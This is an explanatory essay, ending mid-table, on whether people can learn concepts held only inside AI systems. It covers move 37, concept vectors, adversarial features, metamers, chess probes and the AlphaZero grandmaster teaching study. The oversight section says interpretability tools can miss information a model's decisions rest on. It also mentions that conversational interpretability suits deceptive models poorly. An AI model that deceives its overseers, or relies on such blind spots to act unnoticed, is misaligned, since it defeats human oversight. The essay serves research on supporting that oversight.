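# Can humans be trained to perceive concepts that exist only inside AI systems?

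## What it would mean to perceive a machine's concept

Most current artificial intelligence (AI) runs on neural networks, programs that learn from data which patterns matter for a task. Some of those patterns match things people have words for, such as stripes in a photograph or an exposed king in chess, but others may match nothing in human vocabulary or experience. Researchers in interpretability, the field that studies what happens inside these programs, have started to ask whether people could learn such patterns, and learn them well enough to notice them at a glance, as they would a familiar face in a crowd.

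The usual example comes from Go, a board game in which two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid to surround territory. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, played five games in Seoul against Lee Sedol, then one of the strongest professionals in the world. On move 37 of the second game, AlphaGo placed a black stone just beneath a lone white one and abandoned a group of its own stones on the lower half of the board. Cade Metz wrote in Wired that the move might have made sense in another situation but was a complete surprise at that place and time (*The Sadness and Beauty of Watching Google’s AI Play Go*, 2016). In *What was so great about Move 37*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, a viewer recalls that one commentator put the stone on his demonstration board and then moved it, assuming that whoever relayed the moves had made a mistake. Lee took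 between 12 and 15 minutes to reply, depending on the account. *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later* (Dean, 2026) reports that DeepMind's engineers put the chance that a human would have played the move at 1 in 10,000. AlphaGo won the game, and the match by four games to one.

Accounts differ on how much move 37 mattered. Hassabis, who runs DeepMind, calls it decisive in *From games to biology and beyond* (2026) because, about a hundred moves later, the stone was in exactly the right place for AlphaGo. The main developer of KataGo, a later Go program, disagrees in the LessWrong discussion. He writes that modern programs' evaluation of the game hardly changes around that move, and that other moves were about equally good. He thinks it surprised people because its long-term value was hard to judge. The continuations are easy enough to work out, but professionals in 2016 lacked the intuition that the resulting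 shapes could turn out well over the next 50 to 100 moves. Hardly anyone watching could see the position in a way that made the move look natural, whereas KataGo's network gives it about 25% of its initial preference before the program searches ahead.

One move is weak evidence of a concept, though. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) suggests only that AlphaGo may have chosen the move because of a general concept, some pattern on the board that people don't yet understand. To find out more, one has to look inside the program.

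### Activations, representations and concept vectors

A neural network is a long chain of simple calculations. Its input is a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in an image or the contents of each point on a Go board. Each of the many units in the first layer multiplies these numbers by its own weights, adds up the results and applies a simple function to the sum, such as replacing negative numbers with zero. The result is the unit's activation for that input. The next layer takes these activations as its input, and so on until the last layer produces an answer, such as "zebra" or a preference among the legal moves. Training adjusts the weights to improve the answers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers design the training procedure but do not specify what the network learns from it.

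The pattern of activations across a layer is the network's representation of the input at that layer. In image networks, early layers respond to edges and deeper ones to increasingly complex patterns. Researchers have known since the 1980s that networks can also spread a concept over many units, so a search for "the stripe unit" may find nothing even in a network that recognizes stripes well. It is better to look for a combination of activations, such as a concept vector, which is a direction in the space of activations that stands for one concept.

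In a toy layer with three units, a researcher finds that striped pictures produce average activations of (5, 1, 3) and pictures without stripes produce (1, 3, 1). Subtracting the second list from the first gives (4, −2, 2). Only the direction matters, so she can halve this to get (2, −1, 1), her concept vector for stripes. To score a new picture, she multiplies each of its activations by the matching number in the vector and adds the results, an operation called the dot product.

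| Picture | Activations | Dot product with (2, −1, 1) | Stripe score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (4, 1, 3) | 8 − 1 + 3 | 10 |
| B | (1, 4, 1) | 2 − 4 + 1 | −1 |
| C | (4, 6, 1) | 8 − 6 + 1 | 3 |

By this measure, A is strongly striped and B is not. The first unit is as active in C as in A, but C scores low because high activation in the second unit counts against stripes. Someone who looked only at the first unit would wrongly judge C to be striped. The same arithmetic applies to real layers, which have hundreds or thousands of units.

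Been Kim, a researcher at Google DeepMind, developed a tool based on this principle with her colleagues. According to AIhub's *#ICLR2022 invited talk round-up 2* (2022), people collect examples of "striped", the network turns them into activations, and researchers use the resulting vector to test whether the network's "zebra" classification is sensitive to stripes.

All this assumes that concepts lie along straight lines in the space of activations. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) taught chess grandmasters concepts taken from the program AlphaZero. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, they call the assumption strong but say it has a surprising amount of empirical support, and they accept that they may overlook concepts with a more complex form. They define a concept as "a unit of knowledge" that is useful for a task, with everything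 irrelevant removed. For example, someone who has the concept of a beak can pick out the beaks on birds she has never seen. Neither the definition nor the arithmetic requires a concept to have a name. A computer can find directions without human labels, and each direction assigns a score to any input, whether or not anybody can say what the score measures.

### What machines know and what humans know

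Kim draws two overlapping circles, M for what machines know and H for what humans know. The overlap holds what both know, H−M holds what only humans know, and M−H holds the machine-only concepts. In a 2022 keynote, Kim placed move 37 in M−H. "Know" here means that a system represents something and uses it in its task, whether or not it is aware of it.

A program can outplay people by calculating more, without having any machine-only concept. Schut and colleagues therefore exclude raw computing power from M−H, which covers two other sources of superhuman skill: knowledge that people lack, and new ways of reasoning with knowledge they have. Move 37 seems to belong in M−H, because KataGo's network readily proposes it before any search. This evidence is indirect, since KataGo is a different program from AlphaGo.

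The line between concepts that humans and machines share and those they don't is less sharp than a drawing of overlapping circles suggests. Kim (2023), in *Alignment and Interpretability*, illustrates this with *jeong*, a Korean word for an affection that is less than love and more than liking, never romantic, and slow to grow. She can give English speakers that definition in a few seconds, but they would need to hear a good deal about Korean culture to understand the word properly. Concepts that humans and machines appear to share may also be only partly shared. In 2017 OpenAI reported a "sentiment neuron", a single unit whose activation tracked whether a text was positive or negative. Hewitt and colleagues would label its concept "sentiment" with a subscript M, as a reminder that it probably differs from the human concept in systematic ways that nobody has yet worked out.

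H also depends on whose knowledge is counted, and when. A strong professional recognises shapes on a Go board that mean nothing to a beginner, and professionals now practise against programs far stronger than the AlphaGo of 2016. A concept can leave M−H because people learn it, even if the machine stays the same.

### Four grades of grasp

In 1988, the computer scientist Donald Michie offered one answer to when a person counts as having a machine's concept, which *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) takes up. A weak machine learner gets better at its own predictions. A strong one also expresses what it has learned in explicit symbols. An ultra-strong one teaches a person, whose performance then measurably improves. Michie's standard is testable, but it leaves open how the person does the task. A doctor who works through a checklist and a doctor who sees the tumour straight away might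 get the same number of scans right. That difference is central to a question about perception, so four working labels are useful.

| Grade | What the person can do | What a test would find |
|---|---|---|
| Following | Act on the machine's advice | The benefit disappears on unseen cases once the advice stops |
| Stating | Give a rule for the concept | The rule, applied to unseen cases, picks out those with high concept scores |
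| Deliberate recognition | Identify the concept in new cases, given time | Accuracy holds on unseen cases, but answers are slow and get worse under a second task |
| Perceiving | Recognise the concept at once | Accuracy holds at speed and under a second task, and the concept combines with other cues |

Accuracy on unseen cases is the main way to tell following from the rest. The choice of cases matters because a learner may pick up a feature that only tends to accompany the concept. The test set therefore needs lookalikes, cases similar to picture C above, where that feature and the concept score disagree.

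Speed is easy to measure by showing the case briefly, or by timing the answer and comparing it with the time the same person needs for a familiar category. But a quick answer can still come from a crude rule, which is why the second task is needed. If the learner has to count a series of tones while sorting pictures, step-by-step reasoning should suffer because it competes with counting for attention, whereas recognising a friend's face should hardly be affected.

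The last test is for cue integration, which means combining two sources of information into one estimate that is more precise than either alone. Suppose someone judges a distance by eye with a typical error of 4 centimetres, and by a newly learned signal with a typical error of 3. If she relies on whichever source is better, her error stays at 3. If she blends them, giving more weight to the more reliable one, and the two errors are independent, theory predicts an error of 2.4 (the square root of 9 × 16 / 25). An error clearly below 3 is good evidence that she is combining the two sources into a single judgement. She could in principle average them consciously, so the test is most convincing when she has to answer fast.

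People don't have to reach these grades in order. They recognise faces without being able to state a rule for any of them. Someone could also write down a rule correctly and be unable to use it. *The Standard Interpretable Model* (2026) gives the example of a rule with a thousand conditions, which can be well defined and still be more than any human can process.

Move 37 shows how far apart the grades can be. Repeating the move in the same position requires only following. Kim says people may be able to explain it in retrospect, with pages of detail, but do not know how to generalise it, so they cannot even reach stating beyond the single case. The person who opened the LessWrong discussion hoped to look at a series of superficially similar boards, tell where a move of that kind might be a good idea, and explain why. Doing this at leisure would be deliberate recognition combined with stating.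 KataGo's developer doubts that a real explanation in words is practical. If today's professionals have a better feel for such moves, he thinks it comes mostly from practice and feedback with modern programs, and much less from conscious reasoning. He offers no measurements and describes himself as a mid-level amateur player. If he is right, perceiving may sometimes be easier to reach than stating.

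### Why an overseer might want this

An overseer is a person who must judge what an AI system is doing and whether it is acceptable. Interpretability tools mostly help by translating the system's internal states into concepts the overseer already has. This translation can miss information, as the toy layer shows. Suppose the overseer has the stripe vector (2, −1, 1) and a second vector for greenness, (0, 1, 1). Picture A, with activations (4, 1, 3), and picture D, with activations (6, 3, 1), both score 10 for stripes and 4 for green. They look identical to the overseer, but their activations differ along a direction that neither vector detects. Later layers may not use that difference, or they may base the decision on it, in which case the overseer has no warning.

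Kim argues that when a machine behaves in a way nobody prepared for, the cause probably lies in M−H. She gives no count of incidents to support this, but the argument is hard to dismiss because people prepare for what they can describe. She also says her own field pretended for years that M and H were the same. Her main example is a family of tools that mark the pixels supposedly responsible for an image network's decision. In 2018 she and her colleagues scrambled a trained network's weights, making its predictions random, and found that the tools produced almost the same pictures as before. The explanations had felt informative because pixels are familiar to people.

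Leaving out a machine's concepts can also damage an explanation in human terms. *Concept frustration* (2026) examines models that must base their decisions on a list of human concepts. Some machine-derived concepts imply relations among the human ones that contradict what people expect, and such models are less accurate and less interpretable when these concepts are present. Adding the conflicting concept to the list made the human and machine versions consistent again.

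This doesn't prove that the overseer needs to perceive anything, because once somebody has found the direction that separates A from D, a few lines of code can compute the score and raise an alarm. But an overseer who can only obey an alarm about an unnamed quantity is still at the grade of following. She needs some understanding of what triggered the alarm to judge whether it matters.

A person might learn to perceive a machine's concept by studying examples in which it is strongly present, as the grandmasters did with AlphaZero's concepts. A device might turn a model's activations into sounds, images or touches on the skin, which she would learn to read with practice. She might also learn through language, either from new words coined for machine concepts, as Hewitt and colleagues propose, or from conversations in which the model teaches her. Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025) recommend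 the conversational approach in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, but concede that it suits deceptive models poorly.

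## Whether AI systems hold concepts that people lack

Practice, devices and conversation can teach people a machine's concepts only if the machine has some that people lack. It might have such concepts in at least four ways, and the learner's task is different for each.

| Kind of machine-only concept | Example | What the learner has to do |
|---|---|---|
| New combination of known concepts | A chess position where an exposed king and a trapped bishop matter only together | Practise until the familiar parts register as one pattern |
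| Visible regularity without a name | A shape on a Go board that anyone can see and nobody has singled out | Learn where to look, and perhaps coin a word |
| Signal too faint or scattered for the senses | A tiny shift spread over thousands of pixels | Use an instrument that amplifies the signal, then learn to read it |
| Computation with no short description | A score that depends on a thousand interacting conditions | Absorb it from examples, if a brain can approximate it at all |

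The kinds have no sharp boundaries between them, since a combination with enough parts becomes a computation that nobody can summarise. It can also be unclear which kind a case belongs to. For instance, networks can predict a patient's sex from a photograph of the retina, but that alone doesn't show whether they use a visible pattern or a faint one.

### Signals that look like noise

The best evidence for signals beyond human senses comes from adversarial examples, which began as a security problem. An attacker can alter a photograph of a dog so slightly that people notice nothing, but a network that had classified it correctly now labels it a cat. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that the alterations work because they manipulate patterns that really do help to tell dogs from cats, whereas many researchers had regarded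 adversarial examples as malfunctions.

"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" defines a feature as any function f that turns a picture x into a number, scaled so that its average is zero. If pictures belong to two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful when the average of y·f(x) is above zero, which means that f(x) is higher on average for pictures labelled +1. A feature is robustly useful if the average of y·f(x) stays above zero even after an adversary makes the most damaging small change to every picture. A non-robust feature is useful but loses its usefulness under such changes.

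A simplified example shows how a feature can be predictive, fragile and invisible to people. Pictures in CIFAR-10, a standard image collection, are 32 pixels square with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 numbers in all. Suppose each number averages 0.04 standard deviations higher in cats than in dogs and varies independently of the others. A classifier using a single number would then tell the two apart 51% of the time, barely above chance. A classifier using the sum of all 3,072 would be right 87% of the time, because the small differences add up faster than the random variation. But adding 0.04 standard deviations to every number in a typical dog picture, a change nobody would notice, raises its sum to that of a typical cat picture.

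To find out whether real networks use such features, Ilyas and colleagues altered the CIFAR-10 training pictures until a network put each one in a chosen class, then relabelled the pictures to match. To a person, most of the new labels looked wrong. They trained a new network on these pictures and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled ones. When they had chosen the classes at random, the network got 63.3% right, compared with 95.3% after normal training and 10% for guessing. Visible features that leaked into the alterations could explain a little of this accuracy, so they ran a stricter version that gave every dog, for example, the same wrong label. Anything a person could see then pointed to the wrong answer, but the network still got 43.7% right.

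Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, reproduced the result but found that some adversarial examples exploit no pattern in the data. They trained four more copies of a network from different random starting points. If an altered picture also changes the copies' answers, it probably exploits something that all of them learned from the data. If it changes only the attacked network's answer, it probably exploits a flaw specific to that network, which they call an adversarial bug. Ordinary adversarial examples were still mislabelled 95% of the time after the random flips, crops and colour changes routine in training. Examples designed not to change the copies' answers were labelled correctly again 86% of the time. Because a bug carries no information about cats or dogs, a candidate concept from one network should at least also appear in copies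 trained from other starting points.

Even a pattern learned by every model trained on the same pictures may be an artefact of how those pictures were collected. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) distinguishes such artefacts from non-robust features that accompany familiar patterns and look meaningless only in isolation. These features should be easier to teach, because learners can use the familiar patterns to find them. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) asks whether people would use non-robust features in their own categories if they could recognise them. There seems little point in using them to identify cats, whose ears are easy to see, but a doctor looking for early disease might well want them.

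### Where human and machine categories part

Adversarial examples look like the originals to people, but a network classifies them differently. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, studied the reverse. In vision science, metamers are physically different stimuli that people cannot tell apart, such as a pure yellow light and the right mixture of red and green. A model metamer is a picture or sound that produces almost the same activations in a network as a natural one. To make one, the researchers recorded the activations that a photograph produced at some layer, then adjusted random noise step by step until its activations matched. About twenty people in each experiment sorted the resulting images into 16 categories.

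Metamers from early layers closely resembled the photographs. Those from the last layers of ten standard image networks mostly looked like noise, and people classified them little better than chance, although the networks still classified them correctly. Results were similar for two speech networks, where people had to identify which of 793 words they heard. Training without category labels did not solve the problem. Adversarial training, in which a network is trained on adversarial examples with their correct labels, made the metamers easier to recognise, but never as easy as natural pictures.

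Metamers, such as noise that produces the same activations in a network as a picture of an elephant, are weaker evidence for machine-only concepts than they first appear. A network that cannot tell the two apart has discarded information that people use, so the advantage here is human. People can't see the activations that the noise and the elephant share, but other networks usually failed to recognise the metamers too. The metamers that people could recognise tended to be the ones that other networks could. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (Lukas, Mueller and colleagues, 2025) matched pictures to several networks at once. With convolutional networks, even late-layer metamers became recognisable, though the paper tested this with other networks and image-quality measures, not with people. Much of what makes metamers unrecognisable therefore seems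 to be specific to individual networks.

*Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans* (Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues, 2024) more directly compares the properties that people and networks use to judge objects. It used 4.7 million trials in which people saw three objects and picked the odd one out, and derived 68 dimensions that best predicted the choices, such as being related to food. It then simulated 20 million choices by VGG-16, an image network from 2014, by pairing the two pictures with the most similar activations and leaving out the third. The simulated choices gave 70 dimensions.

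The similarities between objects correlated at 0.55 between people and the network, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Human dimensions mostly concerned what things are, while more of the network's concerned how they look or mixed the two. Raters could not assign 9% of the network's dimensions to a type, compared with 7% of the human ones. The network may have more strange concepts than these figures suggest, because the labels hid differences. A dimension that looked like "animal" had low values for some animals and high values for cages and mesh. One that looked like "string" included objects that were not stringy, perhaps because they were thin and curvy. These are good candidates for visible regularities without a name, since anyone can see the cages and mesh but few people would group them with animals. The method may also miss stranger concepts, because it favours dimensions that describe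 each object by a few positive properties.

### Human concepts in chess programs

Chess players have names for many of their concepts, and conventional programs can compute them, so researchers can check whether a network has learned them too. AlphaZero is a good test because it learned chess only by playing against itself. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) fitted a probe for each human concept. A probe is a concept vector tuned so that its score predicts, for example, whether the player is in check. They trained the probes on up to 100,000 positions and tested them on others.

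AlphaZero had learned many human chess concepts. For a typical concept, a probe did poorly on the raw board and on an untrained network, but much better on AlphaZero after about 32,000 of its million training steps. The researchers also predicted AlphaZero's evaluation of a position from the difference in pieces alone, and the weight for each piece settled close to the value that human players usually give it. Nobody had given AlphaZero these values, so it seems that any strong player tends to learn some of the same concepts from the game itself.

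The overlap was incomplete, however. For most concepts, the probes improved over roughly the first ten of AlphaZero's 20 layers and then levelled off or got worse. When the researchers searched the later layers for patterns without using human concepts, they could not explain most of what they found. Some of it may be concepts that people lack, and Schut and colleagues' later comparison of AlphaZero's games with human ones supports this possibility. Some may also reflect chance differences between training runs. In the Ruy Lopez, a classic opening, many experts consider two of Black's replies equally good, but AlphaZero strongly preferred one in two of four training runs and the other in the remaining two.

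In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) found a steeper decline in a transformer (the type of network behind language models) that plays at grandmaster level without searching ahead. Probes for six concepts, including control of the centre, were 70–85% accurate in the early layers but only 50–65% accurate by layer 15 of 18. The researchers describe the later layers as increasingly alien. That is one possible reading, but a network doesn't need to keep a concept in an easily readable form after using it to choose a move. Low probe accuracy shows that a human concept has become hard to find, but it is little evidence of what has replaced it.

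They also tried Chess960, a variant that shuffles the starting positions of the pieces behind the pawns, so that memorised openings become useless. Probes trained on ordinary chess lost 1.5 to 12 percentage points of accuracy on 240 Chess960 positions, with a drop for all six concepts. These losses are smaller than the "10–20%" in the paper's abstract. The transformer also plays much worse at Chess960. Its concept of a knight outpost, a square where a knight is hard to dislodge, seems to depend partly on familiar arrangements of pieces, and in that respect it is narrower than the human concept.

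### Whether networks agree with each other

Concepts peculiar to one network would hardly be worth learning, because the next version might not have them. However, in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) propose that as networks grow more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, whether they learn from pictures or text. They argue that the more tasks a network has to solve, the fewer representations will work for all of them. Among 78 image networks, those that solved more tasks represented pictures more similarly to one another. Better language models also had representations more similar to those of image networks.

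To get these results, researchers find the ten pictures most similar to each picture according to an image network, and the ten captions most similar to its caption according to a language model. They then count how many of these neighbours match. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Back into Plato's Cave* that in a collection of 1,024 pairs, two networks may pick the same neighbours because the collection contains nothing more similar. The overlap fell from 13.5% with 1,024 pairs to 0.8% with 15 million. The two networks share broad categories but organise the details differently. For example, the image network might match a car to one in the same pose, while the language model matches it to one of the same make.

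Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, also found that some similarity measures rise with a network's size even when two representations are unrelated. They shuffled the pairs to measure what scores chance would produce. After they corrected for chance, most of the apparent convergence in overall structure disappeared, but the networks' representations still matched in which items were close neighbours. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) argues that networks share relations of this kind more than exact distances. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports an average similarity for language models of 0.864 before any training and 0.612 after it, so some of the resemblance comes from their architecture. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) adds that similarity may be a spurious correlation unless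 something determines what the representations are about.

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) conclude in *From Plato to Aristotle* that, despite these criticisms, convergence in overall structure remains an open question. They show that these studies use tests of different strictness. Looking for ten neighbours among millions requires much finer agreement than looking among a thousand, which explains at least part of the drop that Koepke and colleagues found. The correction that Gröger and colleagues used can also remove a real trend, because it depends on how they select the layers to compare.

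Strong networks could converge on concepts that people lack, and those would be the machine-only concepts most worth learning. Huh and colleagues concede that different senses may capture different information; for example, touch can convey an object's shape but not its colour. The essay *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* predicts that advanced systems will settle on roughly human concepts of dogs and tables but invent unfamiliar ones in physics, mathematics and specialised activities. That seems plausible, because people are already good at recognising dogs, whereas physicists have replaced their own concepts several times.

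### Concepts that might be closed to people

The philosopher Donald Davidson argued in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1974) that the idea of a set of concepts wholly untranslatable into our own makes no sense. To say that a creature's signals express concepts, an interpreter has to make sense of some of them, which requires assuming that she and the creature agree about a good deal. If she could translate nothing, she would have no grounds for calling the signals a language. Translation can fail in part, but such failures are ambiguous. When a speaker uses a word oddly, he may have a different concept, or the same concept and a false belief. The image network's "animal" dimension is ambiguous in the same way. It could stand for a concept that covers both animals and cages, or for the ordinary concept of an animal, badly applied.

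Thomas Nagel argued that what exists is not limited to what people can conceive. In *What Is It Like to Be a Bat?* (1974), he suggested that humans may never have the concepts to understand some facts, such as what echolocation is like for a bat. In *The View from Nowhere* (1986), he replied to Davidson by imagining people whose minds never develop past the age of nine. They could never understand Maxwell's equations, but would be wrong to infer that there was nothing to understand. Colin McGinn, in *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989), calls a mind "cognitively closed" to a property if it cannot form the concepts needed to grasp that property. Monkeys can grasp things that rats cannot, and people can grasp things that monkeys cannot. He thinks the link between brain and consciousness is real but may be closed to humans.

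These positions are easier to reconcile for networks than for Davidson's foreign speaker, because researchers can inspect and alter a network. People cannot see the features that Ilyas and colleagues studied, but the experiments showed that the features exist and which labels they predict. This gives an interpreter the starting point that Davidson requires but not the concept itself, so the possibility Nagel raised remains open.

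How much this matters depends on the kind of concept. A new combination of existing concepts is translatable by Davidson's standard, since its parts already have names. Nagel's example of nine-year-olds suggests that knowing the parts may not be enough, though a person who can't hold them all in mind may still learn to recognise the whole through practice. A pattern that people can see but haven't named poses no special difficulty for any of the three philosophers, since languages gain words all the time. An English speaker can learn the Korean word *jeong*, for example.

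When signals are faint or scattered, people miss them because of the limits of their senses. An instrument such as an X-ray machine can make an invisible difference visible. An overseer who learns to read the instrument may never know what sensing the signal directly is like, but only needs to tell the cases apart.

McGinn's closure is most plausible for computations with no short description. A person can follow any single multiplication or addition in a network without understanding what millions of them do together. But people learn to recognize faces without being taught a rule, so a concept without a short description need not be closed. Human vision is well suited to faces, though, and only a serious attempt at teaching could show whether it can adapt to a given machine computation. Even if the attempt failed, the lessons might be at fault.

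## Teaching grandmasters concepts extracted from AlphaZero

Schut and colleagues tested directly whether people can learn a machine's concepts. They searched AlphaZero's activations for concepts that human chess games seem to lack, turned each one into a set of puzzles, and gave the puzzles to four of the best players in the world. Chess suited the experiment because players have recorded their knowledge for centuries, so it is fairly clear what humans know. AlphaZero's moves could serve as the answers to the puzzles.

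### From a line of play to a vector

Given a position, AlphaZero's network rates the legal moves and estimates who will win. Monte Carlo tree search then uses these outputs to look ahead through possible moves and replies, concentrating on the promising ones. The resulting tree contains the line of play the search found best for both sides, along with many lines it examined and rejected.

To explain this choice, the researchers looked for concepts that are more present at each move of the chosen line than in a rejected one. A plan to activate the rooks, for example, should leave them more active at each step than a line in which they stay on their starting squares. Such concepts belong to a sequence of positions, so a single position may not reveal them.

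To find one, the researchers record the network's activations at some layer after each move. Write z⁺ₜ for the activations after t moves of the chosen line, and z⁻ₜ for those after t moves of a rejected line. The concept vector v is the solution to this problem:

minimise ‖v‖₁ such that v·z⁺ₜ ≥ v·z⁻ₜ for every depth t up to T

The dot is again the dot product, and ‖v‖₁ is the L1 norm, the sum of the absolute values of the vector's entries. Making this sum small tends to leave most entries at exactly zero, so the vector depends on few units. The method uses this to reflect the requirement that a concept contain nothing irrelevant. The problem is also convex, so a computer can find the best solution without getting stuck on one that is only better than those near it.

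A vector of zeros would satisfy every comparison as written and have the smallest possible norm, so a working version needs a minimum lead. The toy layer below has three units and requires the chosen line to lead by at least 1 at each depth.

| Depth | Chosen line | Rejected line | Lead with (1, 0, 0) | Lead with (1, 0, 1) | Lead with (0, 1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (4, 3, 1) | (2, 2, 2) | 2 | 1 | 1 |
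| 2 | (2, 5, 4) | (3, 4, 2) | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | (3, 6, 3) | (2, 4, 3) | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The vector (1, 0, 0) fails because the rejected line scores higher at depth 2. Both other vectors pass, but (1, 0, 1) has a norm of 2 and (0, 1, 0) has a norm of 1, so the method selects (0, 1, 0). In this example, AlphaZero chooses lines that raise the activation of the second unit.

The real procedure compares the chosen line with several rejected ones, including some that branch off after the first move or two. When AlphaZero picks a line to prevent something, such as the loss of a piece, the researchers reverse the inequality. They also skip pairs of lines that AlphaZero rated about equally, since the choice between those may be arbitrary. As a check, they ran the method on concepts people already have. According to *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero*, a post on the chess site Lichess, these included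 open files, space and particular openings.

A vector that passes all the comparisons may still not represent any concept. The main layer they searched has 16,384 units, far more than the number of comparisons a few lines of play can supply, so many vectors will pass, including some that describe only the position they came from. Poupart (2024), in *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents*, ran into this problem when he extended the approach to Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero. Some of the features he extracted worked like look-up tables for particular lines. A probe trained to tell good lines from worse ones reached F1 scores of only 0.54 to 0.58 on unseen examples. (F1 combines the share of good lines a probe finds with how often the lines it labels good really are. Guessing would score about 0.5 if the two kinds were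 equally common.) He used a different program and method, so his results don't refute the AlphaZero findings, but they do show why extracted vectors need strict filtering.

### What the rank comparison can show

To decide which layers to search for concepts, the researchers ran positions from AlphaZero's games and from grandmasters' games through AlphaZero's network and compared the ranks of the two sets of activations. Rank is the number of independent directions in which a set of activations varies. If three positions produce the activations (1, 0, 2), (2, 0, 4) and (0, 1, 0), the rank is 2, because the second list is twice the first. The researchers used 17,184 positions, more than the number of units in any layer, so that the sample size would not limit the rank.

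| Layer | Rank, AlphaZero's games | Rank, human games | Highest possible rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 728 | 730 | 7,616 |
| 19 | 8,269 | 7,857 | 16,384 |
| 20 | 64 | 64 | 64 |
| 21 | 88 | 86 | 256 |
| 23 | 6,771 | 6,544 | 16,384 |

Layer 19 is the last layer of the network's main body, and layer 23 belongs to the part that proposes moves. At layer 19, positions from AlphaZero's games span 8,269 dimensions and positions from human games span 7,857, so AlphaZero's positions vary in at least 412 directions that the human positions in the sample do not cover. More varied boards probably don't explain the difference, because the rank of the input is slightly lower for AlphaZero's games.

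Schut and colleagues treat rank as an informal proxy for the number of concepts, but it is imprecise. A direction adds to the rank if activations vary along it even slightly, whether or not later layers use it. AlphaZero's network also learned from AlphaZero's games, so it may distinguish more finely among the positions it was trained on. And human games record only the moves people play, so they miss some of what people know. A grandmaster may understand a sacrifice but never risk it. The comparison gave the researchers a good reason to look in layers 19 and 23, but it can't establish that any particular direction there is a concept, or that people lack it.

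### Two filters

To avoid elementary ideas and find ones AlphaZero had learned late in training, the researchers started from positions in its games where two versions of the program disagreed about the best move. The versions were 75 points apart in Elo, the chess rating scale, so the stronger would score about 61% against the weaker.

The researchers next tested whether each candidate concept could help anyone else. They collected prototypes, meaning positions where the same vector scores AlphaZero's chosen line above a rejected one at every depth. In one of them, White's queen and rooks are attacking a weakened black king, and most players would continue the attack by capturing a pawn with a rook. AlphaZero instead moves its queen to the back row, planning to regroup on the other side of the board. This is slow and eases the pressure on the king, but AlphaZero found no other plan that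 kept White's advantage.

The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero, and the teacher was the finished version. For each concept, the researchers picked the latest version that agreed with the teacher on fewer than 20% of the prototypes, so that the student could play chess but apparently had not learned the concept. They trained the student on some of the prototypes until its move preferences were close to the teacher's, then counted how often it chose the teacher's move on prototypes it had not seen. For comparison, they trained other students on random positions from AlphaZero's games.

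Students learned a concept faster from its prototypes than from random positions. After 50 passes through a small set of prototypes, a student did as well on that concept as AlphaZero had after 10,000 to 250,000 steps of ordinary training. But students taught with prototypes also did better on random positions than students taught with random positions. So the prototypes improved their chess in general, and only part of the improvement was specific to the concept.

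This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates. The survivors then faced a test of novelty. The researchers took a number k of the main directions of variation in human games and measured how well a combination of them could rebuild the concept vector. They did the same with k directions from AlphaZero's games and subtracted:

novelty = error using human directions − error using AlphaZero's directions

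Suppose a concept vector is (3, 4), the single human direction allowed is (1, 0), and AlphaZero's is (0, 1). The human direction can rebuild the 3 but misses the 4, for a squared error of 16. AlphaZero's misses the 3, for an error of 9. The novelty score is the difference, 7, so the direction from AlphaZero's games fits the concept better. A concept passed only if its score was positive for every number of directions (k) the researchers tried, and 27.1% of the concepts that survived the first filter failed this one. Out of 1,000 candidates, about 24 would survive the first filter and 17 or 18 both.

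The novelty test is the weaker of the two. The concept vectors came from AlphaZero's games, so directions from those games should fit them better. Any positive score also counts as novel, however small. Schut and colleagues concede that novelty is partly subjective, since almost any new chess idea will resemble an old one, such as a sacrifice for long-term gain. They think a familiar idea can still become a new concept when it applies in positions where people would not think of it. On that view, most of what they found is the first kind of machine-only concept, a new combination of known parts.

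### Four grandmasters and thirteen concepts

*Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero* names the four participants as Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. All have held world championship titles. The researchers chose players at this level because people who already know the most about chess should find it easiest to learn a concept just beyond human knowledge. They did not disclose which player got which score.

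In the first phase, each grandmaster tried to find the best move in four puzzles for each concept. In the second, they saw the same puzzles again with AlphaZero's main line and some alternatives. In the third, they solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. The researchers assigned puzzles to the first or third phase at random. They never explained the concepts in words or indicated which puzzles shared one. The players wrote down their thinking.

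*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the paper, includes some details that the published version omits. The players worked at home and had two hours for the first phase, one for the second and two for the third. A correct move based on wrong reasoning counted as wrong.

| Grandmaster | Concepts | Before teaching | After teaching | Change in percentage points |
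|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |

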